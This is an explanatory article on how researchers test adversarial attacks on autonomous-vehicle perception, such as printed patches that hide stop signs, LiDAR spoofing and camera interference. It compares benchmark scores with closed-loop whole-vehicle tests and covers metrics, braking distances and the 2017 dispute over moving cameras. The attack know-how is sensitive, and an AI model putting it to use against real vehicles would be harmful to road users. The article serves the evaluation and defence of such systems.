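# Testing attacks on autonomous vehicles under real motion, sensor noise and changing conditions

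## Attacks on a vehicle's perception and two ways of testing them

Autonomous vehicles use machine-learning models to find signs, lane markings and other road users in data from their cameras and other sensors. These models can fail on inputs that a person reads easily, and researchers have learned to produce such inputs, called adversarial, on purpose. The usual example is a stop sign with a printed patch of a particular pattern stuck onto it. A driver still recognises the stop sign, but the model that processes the camera image misses it or labels it as something else. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), whose title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", the security field's name for a structured survey, describes stop-sign attacks as the most studied type in the literature on autonomous driving.

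The published evidence for such an attack is often a set of images on which the model errs. These images do not show whether a car driving up to the sign would fail to stop, because a moving car takes many images of the sign from changing distances and the detection model is one part of a longer chain of software. Researchers therefore test attacks in two ways. Benchmark-style evaluation scores an attack by the model's errors on a fixed set of images or frames. System-aware evaluation scores it by what the whole moving vehicle does in a defined situation. The vehicle under test, whose own sensors and motion are part of the evaluation, is called the ego vehicle.

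### From the camera to the brakes

Most driving software runs as a chain of modules, each working on the output of the one before it. The chain starts with the sensors. Cameras take images, LiDAR sends out laser pulses and builds a cloud of points from their reflections, and radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed. One image or LiDAR sweep is called a frame. In *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) put a processing step right after the sensors, in which software filters, synchronises and calibrates the raw data. The software may also combine data from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings, a process called sensor fusion.

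A detection model then returns a list of boxes for the frame, each with a label and a confidence score. For the stop sign, this would be a rectangle around it, the label "stop sign" and a score such as 0.9. The patch acts at this stage, either lowering the score below the level at which the software keeps a detection or changing the label. The model typically processes each frame separately. The tracker then links detections over time and keeps objects on its list through short gaps, so a sign that the model found in twenty frames and missed in the next two normally stays on the list. Prediction estimates where other road users will be a few seconds later. This stage matters little for the patch because a stop sign doesn't move, but it matters much more when the undetected object is a pedestrian.

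Planning combines all this with the ego vehicle's position, and often with a stored map, and picks a path and a speed, which here reaches zero at the stop line. Control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

A detection error has to pass through every later stage before the car does anything unusual. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in another survey, *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences and listed, for each kind of attack, the conditions under which an error passes from one module to the next. For a patched sign, one condition is that the vehicle has no map data listing the sign. Other attacks need an error that lasts over many frames, or one close enough to the vehicle to require an immediate reaction. A false car in the LiDAR data leads directly to hard braking only if it appears right in front of the ego vehicle, and Zhang and colleagues judge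 that false objects nearer than five metres are difficult to produce with current equipment against modern sensors.

Some systems replace most of the chain with a single model that turns sensor data into a path or control commands. Shen and colleagues described these end-to-end designs as demonstrations in 2022, but there is now a body of research evaluating them. Even in these systems, conventional code often sits between the model's output and the wheels, and that code matters when testing attacks.

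### What an attack does and what the attacker knows

Attacks are easiest to sort by their effect. A hiding attack keeps the system from detecting a real object, and the patched stop sign is usually an example. An appearing attack makes the system detect an object that is not there. A misclassification attack makes the system assign the wrong label to an object it detects, such as the wrong number on a speed-limit sign. Spoofing, which means sending a sensor false signals that it registers as real, is a method that can produce more than one of these effects. For example, false LiDAR returns can add an object to the scene or remove one.

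Shen and colleagues divide the consequences of these attacks on the road into safety hazards, such as hitting an undetected car; traffic-rule violations; and loss of mobility, where a false obstacle or a false red light keeps the vehicle stopped. A tester who looks only for collisions would miss the loss of mobility.

Attacks also differ in what they require the attacker to know. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its internal parameters. A black-box attacker knows none of its internals and may have to rely on black-box transfer, preparing the attack on one model and using it against another. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. In the 2022 survey, two thirds of the attacks assumed white-box knowledge and 9.3% were black-box.

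These labels are ambiguous for a vehicle, because the model is only part of it. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) record the attacker's knowledge of the model separately from knowledge of the rest of the system. The most common combination in their sample was full knowledge of the model and black-box knowledge of the system. That assumption is convenient when the model is open-source. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues point out that it is much less plausible for a production car whose manufacturer keeps the model private, unless the model leaks or the attacker's substitute closely resembles it. Someone assessing a reported attack should ask how much the attacker knew about both the model and the rest of the system.

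### Open loop and closed loop

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines an open-loop test as one in which the system's actions do not affect what happens next, and gives recorded driving data as the standard case. If a tester replays a recorded approach to the patched sign and the software commands braking at frame 40, frame 41 still shows the view from a car that did not brake. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's reactions change what its sensors receive next, so if the software brakes at frame 40, frame 41 is taken from slightly further back, with the car moving more slowly.

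This feedback can weaken or strengthen an attack. A car that detects the sign early and slows down collects more frames of it on the remaining stretch, which gives it more chances to detect the sign again. But if the car has begun to drift out of its lane, it views the scene from angles that no recording contains and may then make further errors. An open-loop test cannot measure how such errors accumulate or whether the car recovers from them.

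Benchmark-style evaluation is always open-loop, but an open-loop test can also play a recording through the detector, tracker and planner together. This replay shows whether the tracker bridges gaps in detection and costs far less than driving, but it cannot show where the car would have ended up.

Studies of ordinary driving, with no attacker, give some idea of how badly open-loop scores mislead. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists structural reasons why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree. A recording contains only the situations that the original driver got into, other road users in it do not react, and the details of the controller do not affect the result. Even so, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.90 between published results for eight driving systems on one open-loop and one closed-loop benchmark.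 A correlation of 1 would mean that both benchmarks put the systems in the same order, but some pairs swapped places.

That result is less reassuring for attack tests, many of which concern collisions. The open-loop sub-score for progress along the route correlated with closed-loop performance at 0.83, but the sub-score for avoiding collisions correlated at only 0.45. Eight systems is also a small sample. And because an attack pushes one component into errors that ordinary driving rarely produces, there is no strong reason to expect the 0.90 correlation to hold under attack.

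### The same patch in both tests

Shen and colleagues made the comparison directly. They reproduced three published patterns for hiding stop signs and first scored them as a benchmark would. One measure was the frame-level success rate, the share of single frames in which the attack has its intended effect. Another was the best success rate over any 50 consecutive frames, which other researchers had proposed as a better indicator of whether enough misses accumulate to matter. All three patterns scored highly. One hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within ten metres, and the other two reached 100% on the 50-frame measure at 10 miles per hour.

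They then tested the same patterns in a closed-loop driving simulator, with a tracker, planning and control after the detector, under 45 combinations of speed, light and weather. Two of the patterns never made the car run the stop line, and the third did so only at the lowest speed. The main reason was that the tracker kept a record of the sign while the car braked. The detector had found the sign from further away, before the patch took effect.

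So the same piece of printed paper produced one result above 90% and another near zero, and both were correct. The benchmark measured how often the detector failed, which is useful for comparing or repairing detectors, and it did so cheaply and repeatably. But it did not capture the order and timing of the failures. A frame-level success rate of 90% over 50 frames means the detector still found the sign in five frames. Those five detections may be enough for the car to stop if they are spread over the approach, but may not be if they all come at the very start. For the same reason, a low frame-level rate does not prove that an attack is harmless.

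The system-aware test measures what a safety engineer would want to know, but its result applies only to the situation and software tested. The outcome might change with a different tracker setting, or with a sign that comes into view late around a bend. A pass or fail alone also doesn't show the cause, so to find it the tester has to record each stage's output.

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, show how useful such records are. They tested three complete driving programs from a public competition in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, without changing the programs' code. All three drove the chosen routes without infractions when there was no patch. These runs were the benign control, which shows what errors occur without an attack. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three programs. In the case they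 describe most fully, a patch of random noise at the same spot had no effect, so the car was not just reacting to an odd object on the road.

In two of the programs, patches designed to steer the car off course changed the model's output as intended, but the car stayed in its lane. Both programs contain a rule that compares the model's planned path with the next satellite-navigation target and steers towards the target if the two differ too much. When Wong and colleagues switched this rule off, the car left its lane in one program but not in the other, probably because of the controller that turns the path into steering commands. A benchmark-style evaluation would have scored these patches as successes.

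The stopping result also needs care, because Wong and colleagues switched off the simulator's lighting effects on the patch to keep simulated daylight from bleaching its colours. Their test therefore shows how the driving software responds to a pattern that reaches the camera almost intact. It provides much less evidence about realisability, meaning how far the effect survives when someone physically carries out the attack under ordinary conditions. The tests also covered only two places in one simulated town.

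### How common whole-vehicle tests are

In 2022 tests of the whole system were rare. Shen and colleagues counted 63 entries from 53 papers on attacks and defences, most of them from leading conferences between 2017 and 2021, and found that 74.6% tested only the component. For camera-based object detection, the most studied target, 7.4% included any test of the whole system. All the attack papers in a comparable survey of drone security had tested the system, as had 94% in one on speech recognition. Cost explains part of the gap. Shen and colleagues put the price of a suitable research vehicle at about $250,000, and testing also requires a site and carries a safety risk. They excluded papers that altered images digitally without showing that the change was feasible on a road, so the component-only share across all published work was probably higher.

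Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues collected only attacks shown to cause a system-level failure, which they define as a departure of the vehicle's behaviour from its functional or safety requirements. Their search, which ran to January 2024, returned 9,748 papers, and 21 met all the criteria. They excluded papers that used only a dataset, and papers that ran an attack on an autonomous vehicle but reported only the model's errors. Because they chose the 21 for showing system failures, and filtered heavily by venue and title, the number doesn't indicate how common such tests are. Eighteen of the papers concern cars and three concern drones. Most of the experiments took place in simulators, and the attacks usually targeted the perception stage.

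More recent surveys find the same weakness elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues examined 59 attacks on object detection or localisation and found that researchers had tested only four against a system with sensor fusion, although fusion is widespread in autonomous vehicles. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in a third survey titled *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies from 2019 to 2025 and found that most relied on datasets or simulation. They write that only 15 included real-world testing, but their summary table appears to mark physical test conditions for more, so the figure is rough. Gupta and Passerone still list common datasets, metrics and test protocols as a task for future research.

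None of these surveys repeats the 2022 count, and their samples differ too much to show whether the 74.6% figure has risen or fallen. The argument for testing the whole system has spread, though. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites as a central motivation a 2023 finding by Wang and colleagues that attacks with misdetection rates above 70% can still have no effect on a complete driving system. Such testing has also become cheaper. Wong and colleagues used a free simulator and programs that anyone can download, so they needed no car or driving software of their own.

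## Defining the vehicle, the situation and success before the test

A free simulator makes a whole-vehicle test affordable, but the result still depends on the vehicle, the situation and the definition of success that the tester chooses. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2022), who describe a simulation platform for such tests in *PASS*, point out that two results are comparable only if they come from the same driving scenario and are calculated the same way. Braking distances, for example, differ greatly between highways and local roads. A tester should therefore write down all three choices before the first run. Otherwise, the tester can easily pick the measure that makes the attack look strongest after seeing the results.

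### The three-part system model

The most usable list of things to fix comes from Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*. Their system model has three parts:

- The driving software includes everything around the attacked component, such as the tracker, planner and controller, and the feedback between them and the road.
- The vehicle's physical properties include how hard it can brake, how fast it can steer and where its sensors sit. Control engineers call this part the plant model.
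- The operating situation includes the road, its traffic rules, the normal way of driving there and the attack's goal, such as a collision or a rule violation.

For their own stop-sign test, they filled in the three parts as follows.

| Part | What to fix | Setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driving software | Detector | One of four public models (YOLO v2, v3 and v5, and Faster R-CNN) |
| | Tracker | A common type that predicts where each object will appear next (Kalman filter) |
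| | Planner | Lane-following planner from Apollo, Baidu's driving software |
| | Controller | Standard speed and steering controllers |
| Vehicle | Shortest stopping distance | About 15 m from 30 mph, 20 m from 35 mph |
| | Distance at which the stop line leaves the camera's view | 4 m |
| Situation | Speed | 25, 30 or 35 mph, constant until the car sees the sign |
| | Sign | At the roadside, not straight ahead |
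| | Conditions | Simulated San Francisco street, sunny, noon |
| | Attack's goal | The car passes the stop line |

Wang and colleagues based the detection rates in this test on real video. They filmed printed signs from 45 metres down to 4 metres, split the approach into nine distance bands and calculated how often each detector found the sign in each band. In the simulator, they dropped the sign from the detector's output at random, using the miss rate for the band the car was in. This gives realistic rates at each distance but scatters the misses randomly within a band. Misses in real video may come in clusters, which are harder for a tracker to bridge.

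The tests covered five pairings of an attack with a detector, with ten runs at each speed. The car never passed the stop line, even though the strongest attack hid the sign in 71.2% of frames on average.

Changing a single entry in the table can reverse that verdict. In a further test at 35 mph, Wang and colleagues varied the tracker and the braking rate for one of the attacks. With a tracker that deletes an object after five consecutive missed frames, the car crossed the line in 50% of runs when it braked at 3.4 metres per second squared, and in none when it braked at 6.0. With a six-frame tracker, the figures were 20% and none. Readers need to know the braking rate to tell which of these results to expect.

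The result also depends on which object the attack hides. The same researchers tested a published T-shirt pattern, which hides the wearer from a detector, in the same way with a pedestrian in the road. At 25 mph the car hit the pedestrian in 20% of runs with one detector and in none with the other two. At 35 mph it hit the pedestrian in 100%, 80% and 60% of runs, depending on the detector. Their finding that earlier attacks had no effect on the whole vehicle therefore holds for stop signs at ordinary speeds, but not for hiding attacks in general.

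### Measures of success

Most published tests use one or more of these measures.

| Measure | Calculation | What a tester learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frame-level success rate | Frames with the intended error ÷ all frames | How often the attacked model fails |
| Stop-line violation rate | Runs in which the car passes the line ÷ all runs | Whether the car breaks this rule |
| Collision rate | Runs with a collision ÷ all runs | Whether the car hits something |
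| Near-collisions | Encounters in which the estimated time to a collision falls below a limit | Whether safety margins shrink without a crash |
| Route completion | 100 × distance covered ÷ route length | Whether the car gets to its destination |
| Deviation from lane centre | Sideways distance from the lane centre at each time step | How well the car holds its lane |

The first measure describes a model, while the others describe a vehicle. In a hacking competition that Hu and colleagues organised, one team designed a patch to make a simulated car crash into a truck. The patch had a frame-level success rate above 60% but caused no crash.

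A collision rate depends on which collisions count. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026), a study of driving models, scores at-fault collisions as the share of scenes in which the ego vehicle has at least one collision at its front or side. That is sensible for comparing driving skill. But if an appearing attack makes the car brake hard, the most likely crash is from behind, which this measure would not count.

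Totals can also hide changes. Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, simulated traffic of 1,870 vehicles, a fifth of which sent false radio messages to the others. This attack differs from a patch, but the measurement problem is the same. False messages about vehicle size left the number of collisions at 66, the same as in the benign control, but encounters with less than 1.5 seconds to a collision rose from 794 to 861. When all the attack types ran together, the total was again 66, but in seven of those collisions a vehicle was acting on false information. Gaber and colleagues could tell because they logged each step, from the message's arrival to the speed command and the movement that followed. They used one traffic scenario with fixed random seeds, so chance could account for some of the rise in near-collisions.

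#### Scores for a whole route

For longer drives, researchers often combine several measures into a driving score. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, used the scoring rules from version 1.0 of the Leaderboard, the public competition in the CARLA simulator. Route completion *R* is the percentage of the route that the car covers before it gets stuck or runs out of time. The infraction penalty *P* starts at 1, and every infraction multiplies it by a factor:

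- 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian
- 0.6 for hitting a vehicle
- 0.65 for hitting a fixed object
- 0.7 for running a red light
- 0.8 for running a stop sign

The driving score is then *R* × *P*, so a car that completes the route but hits one vehicle scores 100 × 0.6 = 60.

Sahu and colleagues tested two end-to-end driving programs, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130-metre route with dense traffic. They added blur, coloured strips like those from electromagnetic interference, or ghost objects to every camera frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh.

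The measures gave conflicting results. With blur in every fourth frame, Transfuser completed the route and stayed closer to the lane centre than it had without an attack, averaging 0.13 metres from it instead of 0.23. But its driving score fell from 100 to 18. Given the factors above, an infraction penalty of 0.18 can only mean that it hit one pedestrian and two vehicles. Under severe interference in every frame, Transfuser had a perfect infraction penalty of 1.0, but only because it covered 0.26% of the route, or about three metres.

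In the benign control, with no attack, Interfuser scored 74.24 because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. In some attacked runs, it finished the route without an infraction and scored 100. Without the control, a tester would not know that 74 was its normal score on the route.

Route completion is more useful when read together with the reason a run ended. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) separates runs in which the car freezes from runs in which it leaves the road or its route, and treats freezing as less severe. That ranking depends on where the car stops, since freezing in a fast lane is a serious hazard.

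Driving scores from different studies may not be comparable even when they have the same name. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replace the multiplied factors with

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + Σ *c*ⱼ*n*ⱼ),

where *n*ⱼ is the number of infractions of type *j* and *c*ⱼ is a coefficient for their severity. The CARLA team changed the formula because competitors could raise their scores by stopping early, before the car had a chance to commit more infractions. The old formula has an awkward consequence for attack tests as well: an attack that stops the car halfway can leave it with a better score than one that lets it finish with several collisions. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) uses yet another driving score, which multiplies route completion by an average of frame-by-frame scores for safety, progress and comfort.

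#### Drifting out of the lane

Tests of lane-keeping attacks need to measure how far the car moves sideways. In *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, Sato (2022) notes that the field had scored lane detectors by accuracy and F1, a standard score that combines missed and false detections, without adequate research into whether these scores reflect driving. Sato proposes measuring how far the car would drift if it steered by the detected lanes.

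If success is defined as drift, the test also needs a threshold and a reference line. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), which tested patterns on the road surface, counted an attack as successful if the car moved more than 0.735 metres sideways on a highway, or 0.285 metres on a local road, within 2.5 seconds, the study's figure for a driver's average reaction time. It measured drift from the path the same car took without the attack, whereas Sahu and colleagues measured from the lane centre. Transfuser averaged 0.23 metres from the lane centre without an attack, which is close to the local-road threshold. A tester who applied that threshold to distance from the lane centre would therefore count some ordinary driving as a successful attack.

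### How the goal changes the verdict

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph, and a patch on the sign delays detection until the car is 20 metres from the stop line. If we ignore the software's reaction time, the car needs about 26 metres to stop when braking at 3.4 m/s² and 15 metres at 6.0 m/s². It can still stop at the line by braking at about 4.5 m/s².

The attack succeeded completely if the goal was a missed detection beyond 20 metres. It also succeeded if the goal was late braking, defined as braking harder than 3.4, but it failed if the goal was to make the car cross the line. Only crossing the line can support a claim that the patch makes cars run stop signs, though late braking may deserve its own test because of the traffic behind. Gupta and Passerone recommend the emergency-braking rate as a safety measure, along with how often a human has to intervene.

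Outside testers need a different definition of success for production cars, because they usually can't see the detector's output. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four production models and judged success by the sign display that the driver sees. An attack on a stop sign succeeded if the display failed to show the sign before the car passed it. For a speed-limit sign, they judged the display when the car passed the sign, because these cars show a new limit only then. Success by this measure means that the car didn't show the driver the sign, but it doesn't establish whether the car or the driver would have stopped.

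### The parts of realisability

Realisability covers several separate things, and an attack can do well on one and badly on another.

Wang, Luo and colleagues printed their patterns on large sheets, joined them into full-size signs and filmed them from the driving lane. Earlier studies had moved the camera straight towards the sign and rotated the sign to imitate other angles, which is not how a car passes a sign. Sahu and colleagues added every disturbance to the images in software. Their scores measure the effect of a disturbance once it is in the image, but provide no evidence that someone at the roadside could put it there.

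**Attacker knowledge.** A black-box transfer test measures how well an attack prepared on one model works on a system whose internals the attacker doesn't know. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested three published hiding attacks this way, preparing each on two public models. Of the 30 combinations of attack, preparation model, car and sign type, only two worked, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition and both in all three runs. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the attacks' original papers.

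The published transfer rates also poorly predicted which attacks would work. The attack with a rate of 89.8% failed every time, while one with a rate of 18.9% was one of the two successes. Some of the failures may be due to sign memory, which most of the tested cars had, rather than poor transfer between models.

How long an attack's effect must last depends on the car's software and the attack's goal. At 20 frames per second, an attack must hide an object for 0.3 seconds without a break if the tracker deletes objects after six missed frames, and for two seconds if it waits for 40. If the car remembers signs, an attack that hides a sign has to work at every moment when the car could register it, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once.

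Even brief disturbances can sharply reduce some systems' driving performance. Blur in one frame out of eleven, or roughly twice a second, cut Transfuser's driving score from 100 to 36. However, Sahu and colleagues also found that medium-strength interference left the score at 100 when it hit every fourth frame but cut it to 21.6 when it hit only every eleventh. They suggest that the effect depends on whether the disturbance covers something important in the scene. Much of the difference between these runs may also have been luck.

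Whether people would notice an attack matters because a driver who sees something wrong may take over in time. *Dirty Road Can Attack* therefore judged its patterns from the driver's viewpoint, 2.5 seconds before the attack would succeed. Many other studies use image-similarity formulas as a stand-in for human judgement.

### Avara: testing what drivers notice

*Avara* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested that stand-in with people. Avara is a virtual-reality driving scene with an eye tracker, and the equipment costs less than $2,000. The participant sits in a car that drives itself at 30 mph through three intersections, and can take control at any time. The first stop sign is normal, the second is dirty and the third carries an adversarial pattern. The car stops at the first two and ignores the third. The scene has no detector, because the researchers programmed the car to behave as if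 the attack had worked.

The researchers recorded whether participants took control before the third sign, how long they looked at each sign, and how abnormal they later rated it on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper gives the number of participants as 60 in some places and 89 in others. All were aged 18 to 45, and most had no experience with autonomous vehicles.

Participants rated the dirty sign at 2.28 on average and the adversarial sign at 3.60, and they looked at the adversarial sign for longer. Before any instruction, 42% took control at the third intersection. After the researchers explained adversarial attacks, showed examples and repeated the drive, 64% did, but about a third still let the car run the sign. Practice probably explains some of the increase, since everyone was driving the course for the second time.

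It is harder to tell how much of this was a reaction to the pattern. The adversarial sign always came last and was the only one at which the car failed to slow down, so some participants may have taken over because of the car's behaviour. A normal sign that the car also ignored would have separated the two causes. The researchers had tried putting the adversarial sign second in a pilot, but people were so surprised that they became more cautious at the next intersection. They also brightened the scene and lowered the speed from 45 mph after pilot participants struggled to make out the pattern, so the 42% may be too high for a dim evening or a faster road.

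The comparison between patterns is more informative, because the car behaved the same way with all of them. The study used eight adversarial signs and calculated four common image measures for each. Only the total change in pixel values correlated clearly with taking control, at 0.43. The correlations for the other three measures were between −0.18 and 0.13.

These formulas can be far off. The pattern with the highest score for visible change, 1.0, led 52% of participants to take over, while patterns that look like a shadow on the sign scored only 0.12 to 0.21, yet 81% took over. These shares are hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 42%, so the ranking is safer to use than the exact numbers. Participants' comments help explain the ranking. One saw "a big black hole" on the sign and guessed that it was broken, while another noticed a fainter shadow and thought it looked normal.

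## Vehicle motion: distance, angle, speed and braking

As a car drives towards a stop sign, the sign and any pattern on it grow in the camera image and drift towards the edge of the frame. An attack that works in a photograph taken at five metres may therefore have no effect at 20 metres. A missed detection can make the car run the sign only if it happens while the car still has room to stop.

### How the approach changes the image

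The pinhole model, the simplest description of a camera, gives the size of an object in the image:

image size = focal length × object size ÷ distance

Halving the distance to a sign doubles the width of its image. For a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a figure chosen for illustration, a stop sign 0.76 metres wide appears 34 pixels wide at 45 metres, 76 at 20 metres, 152 at 10 metres and 380 at 4 metres.

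Most of that growth comes at the end. Between 45 and 25 metres the sign gains only 27 pixels, but between 10 and 4 metres it gains 228. A car at constant speed covers the same distance between consecutive frames, so most frames of an approach show a small sign. Wang and colleagues derived in their 2023 stop-sign study that the number of frames per pixel of growth is inversely proportional to the square of the sign's size in the image. The camera therefore takes about four times as many frames while the sign grows from 50 to 51 pixels as while it grows from 100 to 101. A test set with equal numbers of small, medium and large signs gives close-up views far more weight than they have on the road.

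If a sign stands three metres to the side of the camera's path, the line of sight to it is 4° off the driving direction at 45 metres, 17° at 10 metres and 37° at 4 metres. If the camera points straight ahead and the sign faces straight back down the road, the pinhole model predicts that this growing angle moves the sign outwards in the image without changing its shape. The shape changes when the car turns, changes lanes or follows a bend, or when the sign itself stands at an angle. Rotating a sign in front of a fixed camera is therefore a poor substitute for driving past it.

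A pattern can fail at a new distance because the camera no longer records the same detail. Each pixel averages the light from a small area of the sign, and that area grows with distance, so fine detail that is sharp at five metres merges into plain colour at 30 metres. Coarse shapes remain visible from farther away, but they may not fool the detector close up.

An attack's success rate can rise and fall as a vehicle approaches a sign. In a purely simulated test by Wang and colleagues, one pattern hid the sign from the YOLO v2 detector in 98.6% of frames between 4 and 5 metres, in none between 10 and 15 metres, and in 99.1% between 25 and 30 metres. Some of the long-range misses might have happened without the pattern, since YOLO v2 struggles with small signs. The pattern's average success rate was 51.9%, close to its rate in only one of the seven distance bands.

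### The 2017 dispute over moving cameras

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a moving camera makes physical attacks on stop signs largely harmless. Researchers already knew that a model could misread a phone photograph of a printed attack image, but they had taken those photographs at close range.

Lu and colleagues applied three standard attack methods to 100 photographs of stop signs and printed the results on A4 paper. They photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres and ran a YOLO detector on the new photographs. By the pinhole relation, a printed sign 20 centimetres wide at 1.5 metres appears as large as a full-size sign at about six metres.

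At 0.5 metres, the most effective method cut the detection rate from 65% for unaltered prints to 29%. At 1.5 metres, the detector found 27% of the altered prints and 28% of the unaltered ones. Lu and colleagues took this as evidence that distance destroys the effect, but the detector already missed most unaltered prints at 1.5 metres, so there were few detections for the attack to prevent.

The opposite happened with one method's patterns for attacking a classifier, a model that assigns one label to a picture without having to find the object first. These patterns cut the YOLO detection rate from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres, and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. The test used only 30 signs, so the numbers are rough, but these patterns were coarser and apparently worked better from further away. Lu and colleagues concluded that each pattern works best at a particular distance and gets weaker when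 the camera is closer or further away.

They also tested on the road, fixing larger prints to a real stop sign and driving towards it several times. A camera on the windscreen recorded the sign, and the detector processed two frames per second. The detector rarely misread the altered signs. In one case it labelled a sign as a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. They argued that a simple majority vote over recent frames would let the car respond correctly. But at 30 mph, two frames per second means one frame every 6.7 metres, so such a test can easily miss a short stretch in which the pattern works.

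Lu and colleagues acknowledged that much of their attack on the detector acted on outputs unrelated to stop signs, and that they had tested angle only in a small experiment at about 20 centimetres. They left open whether someone could build a pattern that works from most viewpoints. If nobody could, they wrote, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

#### The replies

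*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) showed that such patterns exist, at least for classifiers. The researchers 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with altered surface colours and photographed each 100 times from a wide range of viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle, the intended error, in 82% of photographs, gave another wrong label in 16% and was correct in 2%. It labelled the baseball as espresso, also the intended error, in 59%, gave another wrong label in 31% and was correct in 10%. It recognised ordinary prints of both objects every time.

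The attack also worked in computer-rendered tests of 200 altered objects, each in 100 random poses, where the classifier gave the intended wrong label 83.4% of the time on average. A changing viewpoint is therefore not a defence on its own. But this experiment involved no road, vehicle or detector, and it did not test whether the attack still works as an object grows in the image from a few dozen pixels to several hundred.

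In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) proposed a two-stage test that came closer to driving. In the first stage, they photographed a stop sign from 15 fixed positions, 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away and at angles of up to 60°, with the widest angles only at the shortest distance. They counted a misclassification as a successful attack only if the classifier had read a clean sign correctly from the same position.

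One set of stickers made the classifier label the sign "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions. A second set, which resembled graffiti, worked from 10 of them, and all five failures were at 10 feet or less. Tests done only at close range would have made this second set look weak.

In the second stage, they mounted a smartphone on a car and filmed the sign from about 250 feet (76 metres) until the car had passed it, at speeds of up to 20 mph. They classified every tenth frame. A poster that covered the whole sign succeeded in 100% of these frames, and the stickers in 84.8%. Stickers made for a second classifier succeeded in 87.5%.

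These are high rates for a moving camera, but Eykholt and colleagues had cropped the sign from each frame by hand before classifying it. With less exact cropping, one classifier gave the intended wrong label in 70% of images and the other in 60%. Both still mislabeled at least 90% of the images.

#### Classifiers and detectors

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, focused on the cropping. Cropping a sign tightly and scaling it to a fixed size removes most of what changes during an approach, because signs at 40 metres and 4 metres then reach the classifier at the same size and differ mainly in sharpness. A detector has to find the sign in the full image, and the boxes it draws are often slightly off, so the pattern also shifts within the box from frame to frame.

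Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the videos from the drive-by test. Both detected the altered signs about as well as the clean ones. They published example frames and videos rather than detection rates, saying the effect was too strong to need statistics. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

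Within two months, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) provided such evidence. It reported a video in which YOLO v2 detected a stickered stop sign only when the camera was close to it, and added that a car which detects a sign from only a few feet away probably can't brake in time. This remark moved the argument from how many frames the attack works in to where on the approach those frames occur, although the note gives no speeds or braking distances.

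*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) later reported the full results. The table shows the share of video frames in which each detector missed the sign.

| Setting | YOLO v2, poster | YOLO v2, stickers | Faster R-CNN, poster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.9% |
| Outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% | 40.2% |

Eykholt and colleagues developed the poster using YOLO v2, so the Faster R-CNN figures measure black-box transfer. All the rates were lower outdoors, and the rate for the transferred attack dropped the most.

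Lu and colleagues were right that results for a classifier don't carry over to a detector, but wrong if they expected detectors to resist attacks for long. Their argument about the whole approach held up better, since the 2018 experiments covered distances of up to 30 feet (about nine metres) and Eykholt and colleagues left moving vehicles to future work. Whether nine metres is enough depends on how quickly the car can stop.

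### The last point at which the car can brake

A car travelling at speed *v* that brakes at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of

*d* = *v*² ÷ 2*a*

to stop. Wang and colleagues use 6 m/s² as a car's maximum braking rate and 3.4 m/s² as a safe one. The next table works out the distances at 6 m/s², along with how far the car moves between frames if its camera takes 20 per second. The last column counts the frames between 45 metres, where the study's footage began, and the last point at which the car can brake and still stop at the line.

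| Speed | Stopping distance | Movement per frame | Frames before the last braking point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 10 m | 0.56 m | about 62 |
| 30 mph (13.4 m/s) | 15 m | 0.67 m | about 45 |
| 35 mph (15.6 m/s) | 20 m | 0.78 m | about 31 |

A car at 35 mph is 40% faster than one at 25 mph, but its stopping distance is twice as long and its camera takes half as many useful frames. An attack can therefore fail at one speed and succeed at a slightly higher one, even if the detector's miss rate at each distance stays the same.

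The real deadline is somewhat earlier than the table shows. At 30 mph, the car travels 1.3 metres during every tenth of a second of processing. If the tracker needs four detections in a row before it lists an object, the car travels another two metres between the first detection and the fourth.

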